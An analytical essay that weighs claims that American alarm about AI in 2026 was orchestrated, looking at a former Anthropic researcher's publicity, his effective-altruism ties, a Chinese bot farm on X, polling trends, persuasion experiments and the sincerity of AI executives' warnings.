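On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had told Fox News that no third parties were involved. DEY. also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and, by Pirate Wires' account, many other prominent people who warn about AI. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), posted on the conservative forum Free Republic, copies the X post in which Pirate Wires announced the story.

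Pirate Wires based its claim that DEY. booked interviews for Coxon on two anonymous sources and an email seeking an interview for 9 September. The claim is probably true, because Coxon was 27, had never been in the news before and was suddenly dealing with many American news outlets.

The more serious allegation is that the firm booked Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in advance for interviews that would overlap with Coxon going public. It rests on a single source, who Pirate Wires says has direct knowledge.

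The email can't show who planned the post. The time it was sent matters more than the date of the interview as evidence of whether DEY. knew about the post in advance. Coxon published it late on Tuesday 8 September. Television producers often book guests within hours, so a publicist who first heard of him on Wednesday morning could still have sought an interview for that day. But if DEY. sent the email before Tuesday evening, the firm knew the post was coming.

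If true, the claim about Soares would be better evidence of planning, because the firm would have needed to know the date. But the firm could have learned the date without choosing it. The Journal's reporters may have called Soares for comment while preparing the exclusive, or an advocate Coxon had told may have mentioned the date. Soares also gives interviews as part of his job, so it would help to know whether he gave more than usual that week.

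Coxon's denial to Fox News was false, on the natural reading, if DEY. was already booking his interviews when he made it. He may have meant only that no organisation had put him up to resigning, and knowing the exact question he was answering would help to settle this. A false answer would be a good reason to distrust what he says about his own publicity, but a much weaker reason to doubt his claim about what his colleagues believe, because Evan Hubinger and others confirmed that under their own names.

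It remains unknown whether Coxon or DEY. made the first approach, when they started working together and, most importantly, who paid. If Coxon paid the firm himself, or it worked for free, he had a publicist and was less than frank about it. If a donor or an advocacy group paid the firm to promote him without disclosing it, that would be inauthentic amplification, even though Coxon was a real person giving his real opinion. Pirate Wires is right that the public has an interest in knowing.

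Like Coxon, Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who gave the Journal the company's internal research in 2021, had a public relations firm. A former aide to Barack Obama had founded it, and Facebook's defenders emphasized this. But Haugen also had thousands of pages of documents, which reporters could check regardless of who arranged her interviews. Coxon leaked no documents, so his audience had to rely more on his word and has more reason to care who was helping him.

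A dated contract or invoice would answer most of these questions, and Coxon and DEY. would presumably each have a copy. DEY.'s bookings for Soares in August and September would show whether his schedule changed before the post. In its announcement, Pirate Wires doesn't accuse any party or politician of involvement, so even if the announcement is entirely correct, it is evidence for the network accusation and not for the claim that Democrats arranged the alarm.

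### Coxon's links to effective altruism

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and dislikes the safety movement, had made a broader case nine days earlier in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He argues that the press told the story backwards. By his account, Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he ever worked on a large language model, joined the laboratories with that outlook, and timed his departure with the support of a movement that knows how to handle the media.

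Goertzel's evidence is mostly biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks donations, says he received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has received money from the same donors, has for years advised talented young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

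If the details are right, Coxon was close to effective altruism before he went to OpenAI. This weakens the version of his story in which an ordinary engineer sees something frightening at work, but it doesn't show that anyone planned his resignation. A $20,000 scholarship four years earlier would have given its funder little influence over someone who had since worked for two of the best-paying employers in the world, and many people who took the advice of 80,000 Hours still work at the laboratories.

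Goertzel thinks the timing of the resignation "probably wasn't a tremendous coincidence". He may be right, but a person can time a resignation well without anyone's help. Goertzel also says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and points out that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Coxon would probably not have told a magazine this if he were hiding an agenda.

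Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on the same day as the post. The timing looks suspicious, but either man could have caused the overlap alone. Coxon might have known when the episode was due and posted to match it. The overlap could equally be chance, since Rogan publishes several episodes a week and AI was already in the news. It would help to know when Kokotajlo recorded the episode and whether Coxon knew its release date.

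### The Chinese accounts on X

Fake accounts would be a much more serious matter than a publicist. On Thursday 27 August, X announced that its safety team had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X thought posts from 200 of them could "manipulate a legitimate debate" over AI and energy in the United States. The accounts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, according to X's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

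The headlines claimed more than the announcement did. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) implied that the accounts had an effect, and the full headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* said they had "thousands of followers". The 200 accounts were one in a thousand of the farm's accounts, and X did not name any of the 200.

The idea that China was behind opposition to data centres had circulated since at least early June. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) described AI groups' case for it, which included some accounts that weren't Chinese. One, a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers and repeatedly posted that data centres would harm the state. A sister page did the same for Kansas.

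Those pages show that foreign accounts can find an audience. But a page run from Bangladesh isn't evidence of a Chinese operation. People abroad also run pages about American towns just to earn money from the traffic, and anger about data centres was drawing plenty of traffic in 2026.

OpenAI had better evidence of Chinese involvement. Its June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese and asked for short comments in English from imaginary Americans, as well as comic strips about the price of electricity. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which discussed how to build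 convincing accounts and avoid detection.

The campaigns OpenAI and X reported were probably at least partly the same one. Both used AI-generated cartoons, links to genuine news about the grid, and the unusual hashtag #capacityauction. The second campaign in OpenAI's report attacked American tariffs, and the accounts spreading it were connected to others that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI doesn't describe either campaign in its report as warning that AI might kill everyone.

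### Linvill's search

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked X's announcement within a day. Clemson has a system that keeps data from accounts X has suspended. Linvill took the hashtag #capacityauction from the screenshots X had published and searched for it. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, relays the results from Business Insider, which had seen Linvill's spreadsheet.

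The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, and none of the 59 had any engagement. He thinks X suspended them before they could build a following. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, and he called the affair a "non-story".

The hashtag was a clever search term because hardly anyone would use it by accident, whereas "data centre" would have returned posts from huge numbers of real Americans. It refers to the auctions in which PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, buys generating capacity for future years. The latest auction had cleared at the maximum price allowed and still fallen short of PJM's reliability target. The bots were therefore promoting a real problem, often through links to accurate local news.

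A search for one hashtag will miss posts that didn't use it, though. Linvill's 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200 that X counted. The spreadsheet has each account posting two or three times, so 59 accounts would have published at least 118 posts, not 90. Some of their posts probably didn't include the hashtag. The other accounts could have been more successful, and only X knows which they were.

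Linvill's statement that nobody saw the posts also goes a little beyond his data. Engagement means likes, reposts and replies, and people read many posts without doing any of these. *Digital Yard Signs*, an earlier Clemson study of a fake political network on X, found that the accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, yet a typical post got several dozen views. Those accounts only replied to other people's posts, so anyone reading the original conversation might see the replies.

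Even on generous assumptions, the propaganda reached a tiny audience. If all 200 accounts had posted three times and each post had got 50 views, the total would be 30,000. X's announcement exposing the accounts got 3.2 million views, about a hundred times as many.

Linvill had been sceptical before he looked. In June he told Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that his team, which tracks foreign campaigns, hadn't found much Chinese activity on the subject. But OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because it needs data centres and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition to them. Yet it too found no evidence that the data-centre campaign it identified had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, according to Gadget Review's *China Used ChatGPT to Stoke US Data Center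 Backlash, But Nobody Listened*.

### Effort and impact

Renée DiResta used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that examined accounts the platforms had removed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) says her team constantly stressed that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. The number of fake accounts shows how hard somebody tried, but not whether anyone paid attention.

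Her example is the 2022 midterms. That October, Twitter, as X was then called, gave researchers the posts of six networks of fake accounts that had targeted the elections. It connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. They had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, had no likes. The most successful got 31,303 engagements. Real Americans continued to dominate the conversations the networks were trying to join.

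That one tweet is a reason not to rely on averages alone. A network can reach a wide audience through a single post that a celebrity or reporter picks up, and an analyst who looked only at the typical tweet would miss it. This is why OpenAI checked whether the posts had spread beyond the operators' own accounts, and why it would be useful to see the posts of all 200 accounts that X found.

DiResta also explains why outsiders need to see the data. A platform can see internet addresses, devices and login times, so it may know that a network operates from China but not who runs it or whether the government ordered it. Researchers can follow the same people across several platforms, and they sometimes find evidence that contradicts the platform's explanation. DiResta has an interest in this argument, because Republicans accused her former group of censorship and she wants such work to resume.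 Her point about X still holds, since Linvill had to work backwards from a screenshot to learn anything about accounts that X could have listed.

The Chinese accounts are very weak evidence that someone faked the alarm of September 2026, because the posts Linvill found were eight months old by then and concerned electricity bills. A critic could suggest that the bots contributed indirectly, by making Americans hostile to data centres and therefore receptive to Coxon, but that could have happened only if Americans had seen the posts.

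### Fake accounts and Coxon's post

Neither Linvill's search nor OpenAI's report addresses whether fake accounts inflated the reach of Coxon's own post. The question is reasonable because the post was on X, where a 200,000-account bot farm had just come to light. In its announcement, Pirate Wires alleges that Coxon had a publicist but does not allege that he used bots.

Most of an audience that size would be difficult to fake. If every account in the farm that X described had opened the post 100 times, that would have added 20 million views, about a seventh of the 142 million that Axios reported after 36 hours. Real senators, television producers and Anthropic researchers also responded.

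A small number of fakes could have mattered more at the start. X's software recommends posts that are getting a lot of attention, so a burst of fake likes and reposts in the first hour might put a post in front of many real people. Journalists then reported the view count as news, which brought in more readers, much as Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades would predict. The accounts that promoted the post on Tuesday night are therefore much better evidence of whether the alarm was coordinated or faked than those that joined in on Thursday.

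X could settle most of this by showing independent researchers which accounts liked or reposted the post in its first few hours, when each did so, and when each account was created. Researchers would look for large groups of new accounts with few followers that acted within seconds of one another or copied one another's words. X could also disclose how many of the views came from accounts it has since suspended, and whether anyone paid to promote the post. Outsiders should do the analysis because X's owner, Elon Musk, has an interest on both sides, as he sells AI and also warns about it.

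They would need to run the same analysis on other posts that spread as fast, because spam accounts attach themselves to anything popular. Suppose 5% of the early reposts came from fake accounts. That would sound bad for Coxon, but if a footballer's retirement announcement had the same percentage, the figure would reflect spam on X generally and wouldn't be evidence against Coxon.

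## Whether public concern follows campaigns and elections

The view count on Coxon's post shows how far it spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Opinion polls are better evidence of that. If Democrats manufactured fear of AI to win elections, concern should rise as a federal election approaches and fade afterward. It should rise mostly among the party's own voters, and people in countries with no vote coming should be less alarmed. If the donor network manufactured the fear, concern should instead follow the network's money and campaigns.

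A poll can test these predictions only if it repeats an earlier question, because wording affects the answers so much. In an NBC poll from early 2026, 26% of respondents felt positive about AI and 46% negative (Fortune, 2026). In July, the polling company HarrisX found that 56% of voters had a favourable view and 36% an unfavourable one, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). The gap more likely arose because NBC made it easier to stay neutral than because AI doubled in popularity during a backlash. NBC's two figures leave out 28% of respondents, and HarrisX's leave out only 8%.

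### Two repeated questions

Comparable long-run data on AI is rare, as the statistics site Our World in Data notes, but two series are long enough to be useful. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 adults how worried they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November. Later readings come from a 2024 survey reported by the trade site MarketingProfs and from YouGov (2025).

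| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Federal election |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | | None that year |
| December 2022 | 38% | | A month after the midterms |
| April 2023 | | 46% | None that year |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | | None that year |
| November 2023 | | 43% | None that year |
| August 2024 | 51% | | Twelve weeks before the presidential vote |
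| November–December 2024 | | 36% | Three weeks after it |
| March 2025 | | 37% | None that year |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% | None that year |
| June 2026 | 52% | | Four months before the midterms |

The biggest change in either series came in 2023. Pew's figure rose 14 points between December 2022 and the following summer, when the next federal election was more than a year away, and it has barely moved since. YouGov's figure was highest in April 2023 and lowest just after the 2024 presidential election. (Pew used a longer wording in 2021, but the shorter one produced almost the same result a year later.)

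Nirit Weiss-Blatt's chronology matches these polls. She called 2023 the year of AI panic and thought the panic peaked and then fell during 2024. If elections drove the panic, it should have risen as the 2024 election approached. Weiss-Blatt is a fierce critic of the advocates, so she had no reason to arrange the dates in their favour.

Responses to another YouGov question followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, though the partisan theory predicts that concern would fade over those months. The share was still 46% in April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

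Other polling series fit the partisan theory less neatly. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. The improvement spans a presidential election year, which counts against the theory, but the theory does predict a downturn in a midterm year. Research!America (2026), a health research group, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential and one about risks such as job loss and lost privacy. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in the third quarter of 2020, just before a presidential election, to 49% in 2026. That looks more like a long-term rise than an electoral cycle, though there are only four readings.

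### Campaigns and news coverage in 2023

The jump in public concern in 2023 is evidence against elections as a cause, but campaigns could have contributed, since the pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in the first half of that year. The releases of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023 could also explain the jump.

News coverage changed at the same time. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed 5,846 news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists linked the technology more closely with danger. ChatGPT, the increased coverage and two organised warnings all reached the public together, so nobody can tell from a national poll which of them made people more afraid.

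YouGov's survey dates allow a rough test of whether campaigns raise concern, because the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, between the first two surveys. Concern about extinction was three points lower in November than in April. That difference is barely larger than sampling error, so the year's most famous warning seems to have had no lasting effect on this measure. Yet Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared that year that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate", as Techdirt recounts.

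Public fear also did not grow with the funding. By Weiss-Blatt's count, effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk by the end of 2023 and $1.6 billion by the end of 2024. Much of that increase comes from a change in her accounting, because she had since learned that the Future of Life Institute had turned a gift of cryptocurrency into $665 million. Still, she reports in Techdirt that the campaigning intensified in 2024, and she lists grants of $7.5 million and $4.3 million to two YouTube channels that have made videos about AI risk. YouGov's figure fell from 43% to 36% between November 2023 and the end of 2024. David Sacks could argue that it would have fallen further without the grants, but he would need evidence.

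### Young adults

Pew's national figure is flat, but concern changed considerably within some age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in August 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

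Sasha Stone argued that Democrats were spreading fear of AI in September to get young voters to the polls. Young people had already become much more worried by then. Half of the 16-point rise came in the ten months to June 2025, a period mostly after the presidential election. Democrats had good reason to talk about AI if they wanted young people's votes, but the timing suggests that they were following young voters more than leading them.

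### An effect the polls would miss

These surveys could easily miss a short-lived rise before an election. YouGov's 2024 survey began on 27 November, 22 days after the vote, so it would not have detected a fear of extinction that jumped in October and collapsed in mid-November. Pew's survey from that August makes a long build-up unlikely, but it came before the last two months of the campaign, when campaigning is most intense.

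The 2022 and 2024 elections are also a weaker test than they appear, because neither party made AI a major issue in them. The absence of a rise in 2024 shows that elections don't automatically increase fear of AI, but not what happens when candidates talk about AI every day, as they did in 2026.

In 2026, however, the causes are hard to separate, because the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's post and the companies' call for a slowdown all came in the four months before the vote. National polls from that autumn would show a rise in concern whether the technology, the warnings or the candidates caused it. Comparing districts would be more useful. If campaigning caused the fear, it should have grown most where races were close and voters saw the most political advertising, and least in safe districts, where people saw fewer political ads but watched the same national news.

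Pew and YouGov can properly test the prediction that fear of AI fades after an election by repeating their questions in 2027, a year with no federal election. A drop in concern would not prove the prediction right, since changes in AI news could also cause one. If concern were still high next summer, that would be harder to explain under the partisan theory.

### Data centres and Hammer's "sea change"

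The clearest change in public opinion before September was over data centres. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all dated it to February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. In the same weeks, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that just under half of respondents (49%) opposed new data centres in their own area, while 21% were in favour and 30% took neither side.

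This was six months before Coxon's post. The first primaries took place in March, so a critic could argue that candidates were already stirring up opposition. Electricity prices are a better explanation. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) describes a poll in which 29% of voters named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed data centres but moved to restrict them that summer.

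This change is easily mistaken for a different one, as when Hammer inferred a "sea change" from polls on two different subjects. In a Navigator Research poll from December 2025, Americans were split about equally between favouring data centres, opposing them and having no strong view. In the Politico poll nine months later, 63% thought AI could destroy humanity.

Someone might have no opinion about data centres and have always thought there was a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. She would be in Navigator's undecided third in December and in Politico's alarmed majority in September. By Hammer's method, she would count as having joined a panic between the two polls, even though her views hadn't changed.

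The comparison needs to cover the same subject at both dates. Hammer would have been right about data centres. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) cites an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that shows about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones by October 2026. Opposition had risen from roughly a third in ten months, which is enough to call a sea change, although much of the rise happened by March and few people oppose data centres out of fear that AI will end the world.

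For extinction, a better starting point is a Yahoo and YouGov poll from late October 2025, in which most Americans already thought AI would destroy humanity one day, as Android Central reported in *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*. That was more than ten months before Hammer pointed to such a majority. The comparison is still loose, because the Politico figure includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" chance (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). When a poll asked 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026 whether extinction from AI was likely, only 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These differences probably reflect how each pollster described the chance, rather than a collapse in concern over the winter and a recovery by autumn.

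### Before and after Coxon's post

Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after September's alarm. Its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the 30th, found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Six months later, and three weeks after the post, the share was 53%, which the later report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes as little changed. Views of AI in daily life had become more negative before Coxon resigned, and the heavily publicised warning hardly affected them.

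Opinion about the pace of AI also changed less than that autumn's headlines suggested. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of adults held that view, compared with 59% in a Fox News poll in January. The two pollsters sampled different groups, so the five-point gap may not reflect any change in opinion.

Fear of extinction did rise. In September 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. If moderates fell in between, the national figure was above the 43% of June 2025, probably by several points. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", but that is a much weaker claim than the one in YouGov's question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about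 AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Coxon, the company heads and the candidates may all have contributed to this rise. The rise is smaller than the coverage implied, because more than four in ten Americans were already worried about extinction in April 2023, when Coxon was unknown and no election was near.

### Democrats and Republicans

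YouGov's figures by ideology are the best polling evidence for the partisan accusation. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives feared extinction from AI, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the share had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives. A campaign aimed at Democratic voters would produce this pattern.

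A change of president could also shift concern about AI between the parties. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) showed that people often adopt the views of politicians they already support, and many distrust whatever the other party's president promotes. Republicans were the more worried party under Joe Biden. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the parties were level, with 50% and 51% more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Pew's national figure hardly changed over that period, so Democrats must have become more worried relative to Republicans long before the midterm campaigns began.

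The partisan gap seems to have widened in stages. The research group Clearer Thinking measured 16 worries about AI in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also found little polarisation that month. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about some technology ending the human race. That question didn't single out AI, but the nine-point gap came six months before Coxon's post.

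The gap between the parties looked wider still after Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. In a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Independents were twice as far from Republicans as from Democrats, which suggests that Republicans were the outliers, perhaps because they were following the president. Confirming that would require a poll that asked the same question just before 14 September.

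Other polls from the same month found much less division. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, and the 17% who were "almost certain" of it came equally from both groups. The groups differed more on pausing AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported.

### Countries without a vote

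British polling offers a rough check. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival jumped ten points after six years of tracking. Britain held no general election until the following year. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry growing again in September 2026, after a week of warnings. Britons could not vote in the US midterms, but they read much the same news as Americans, so their worry may have had American causes.

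Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a survey of 25 countries conducted that spring. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

In these results, concern was not consistently higher in countries that held national elections. South Korea elected a president that June and had the lowest concern. Australia voted in May and was among the most worried countries, but so were the United States and Italy, which had no national election that year.

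AI safety donors have spent far less in Italy, Brazil and Greece than in the United States, yet people there were about as worried. This weakens Sacks's claim that donors are to blame for American distrust, which he made after comparing the United States with China alone. He could reply that American institutes influence the world's press, but that wouldn't explain why South Koreans, who can read the same reports, were less worried. Differences in economic growth, trust in government and experience with technology probably matter more than donors' spending.

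### Extinction, jobs, bills and children

Extinction is far from Americans' main worry about technology. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, compared with 41% who were concerned about the end of humanity. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of the end of the world worried more people than AI did.

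The same ordering appears in questions about AI alone. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters in an April 2026 Fox News poll said by 63% to 13% that AI hurts privacy more than it helps, and by 56% to 21% that it hurts job creation. In September, after weeks of talk about AI systems escaping control, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents.

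Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Far fewer expect to be harmed themselves. In five YouGov surveys between July 2023 and April 2026, 34% to 36% of workers were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or cut their hours or pay. In a sixth, from late 2024, 72% of respondents were not concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that Americans predicted job losses, but workers did not expect to be affected themselves.

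Answers to one question about jobs do move as the election theory predicts. In August 2024, before a presidential vote, 48% of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. That figure fell to 31% in June 2025, when no election was near, and rose to 41% by April 2026. The samples are small, with about 500 workers in the latest, but a 17-point fall is too large to be sampling error alone. However, AI was a minor topic in the 2024 campaign, so it's hard to see how that election would have produced the fear. Three readings can also match the election calendar by coincidence, especially when someone has looked through a dozen other questions first.

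Anyone measuring a campaign's effects therefore has to specify which fear it spread. Advocates who warn about extinction aren't responsible for anger over electricity bills. Some advocacy groups also campaign on jobs and children, and the network accusation is more plausible for those issues, but worry also comes from people's own experience, such as paying a monthly bill or seeing a child talk to a chatbot all evening.

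### Experiments on persuasion

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a message, because researchers decide at random who sees it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports the most relevant ones, three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and all then rated how much various risks worried them.

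The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe. This supports the idea that warnings have some effect on readers, which Sacks and the advocates would both accept. But participants worried more about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. Reading about catastrophe did not reduce their worry about present harms.

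Hoes and Gilardi's study directly tests the claim, made by Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. Reading about one danger did not seem to make individuals worry less about others. The distraction argument could still be right about Congress, which has limited time and passes few bills. The study also measured reactions soon after people had read a few headlines, which is a poor guide to the effect of three years of news.

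Andrew Ng drew a different lesson from a British group's tests of alarming messages, writing in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that warnings of extinction had largely failed. He said that messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and that those about job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. Ng took the study from Weiss-Blatt's blog and doesn't describe its sample or give the size of the effects, which makes his account hard to compare with a published experiment. The two findings are compatible, since a headline can raise someone's concern about extinction without making them want to act.

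Ng reasonably fears that campaigners will now choose whichever message alarms people most. But his evidence undercuts the accusation that money spent on warnings of extinction turned the public against AI. If those warnings mostly failed, the spending can't explain much of the public's hostility.

Persuasion also depends on who is speaking. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read the views of a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded few students when he argued for weaker courts, but was highly persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest. By the same logic, an AI company's warning should convince only people who think it will cost the company money.

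The 2026 polls don't fit this perfectly. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about the same proportion were concerned about human survival. Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Some people may have believed the warnings because they seemed to go against the companies' interests. Others may have been worried already, because someone who distrusts a company is likely to expect its products to be harmful. An experiment could separate these groups by attributing the same statement about AI to a chief executive with shares to sell, an academic and an employee who has just resigned.

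### AI and the vote on 3 November

For the partisan strategy to work, fear of AI had to change how people voted, or whether they did. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but didn't list it. Some may have thought a vote for Congress wouldn't do much to change that risk. Others probably gave the pollster an answer that doesn't affect how they act.

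AI drew more attention in September, but the Democrats didn't gain much of a lead on the issue. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's record on it, but his overall approval was also low, at below 40% in most polls. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, so few would have objected to a candidate who promised both.

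Four days before the vote, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed letting companies build superintelligence. The headline goes further than the finding, because voters oppose many things that don't affect how they vote. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found in the spring that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. It is hard for either party to win votes on an issue when supporters of both want roughly the same thing.

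Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue and said candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI probably didn't decide many votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Even if Democratic strategists did plan to win the House by raising fear of extinction, most of their candidates seem to have talked about electricity bills instead.

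## Whether the people who warn believe what they say

About a quarter of the people Politico polled in September 2026 thought that AI executives' warnings were a marketing stunt. Nobody can directly observe whether the executives are sincere, but some statements are harder to fake than others. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, showed that an act can reveal a hidden quality only if it is more burdensome for people who lack that quality than for people who have it. A costly signal of sincerity is therefore an act that would be more burdensome for someone who didn't believe what they were saying.

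A television interview is weak evidence that someone believes their own warning, because they give up almost nothing by doing it. Resigning is stronger evidence if the company pays its staff in fast-rising shares, since the person leaving may lose a lot of money. A private email takes little effort, but its author has less reason to pretend if they don't expect outsiders to read it.

### What people gave up by leaving

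Anthropic's employees must stay for six months to keep any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Someone pretending to be afraid could have waited two more months, collected the first shares and then posted the same warning. Someone who thought the world might end within a few years would have minded the loss less, so his resignation meets Spence's condition.

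Coxon's departure is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears, though. He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career in AI. His post criticised OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, so it would lower the value of those shares if such warnings hurt AI companies, and raise it if fear works as marketing. His Anthropic shares would have started to vest around 8 November, five days after the midterms, so a critic can argue that he left early because waiting would have missed the election. Even then, he would have given up his own money for the timing, which people seldom do for a cause they don't believe in.

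The vesting dates also come from Coxon. If he falsely denied to Fox News that third parties were involved, that would be a reason to check the dates with Anthropic, which knows them and had good reason to correct him. A false denial wouldn't show that he was unafraid of AI, because sincere people also hire publicists, and some are embarrassed about it. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, which someone inventing a scare would be unlikely to volunteer.

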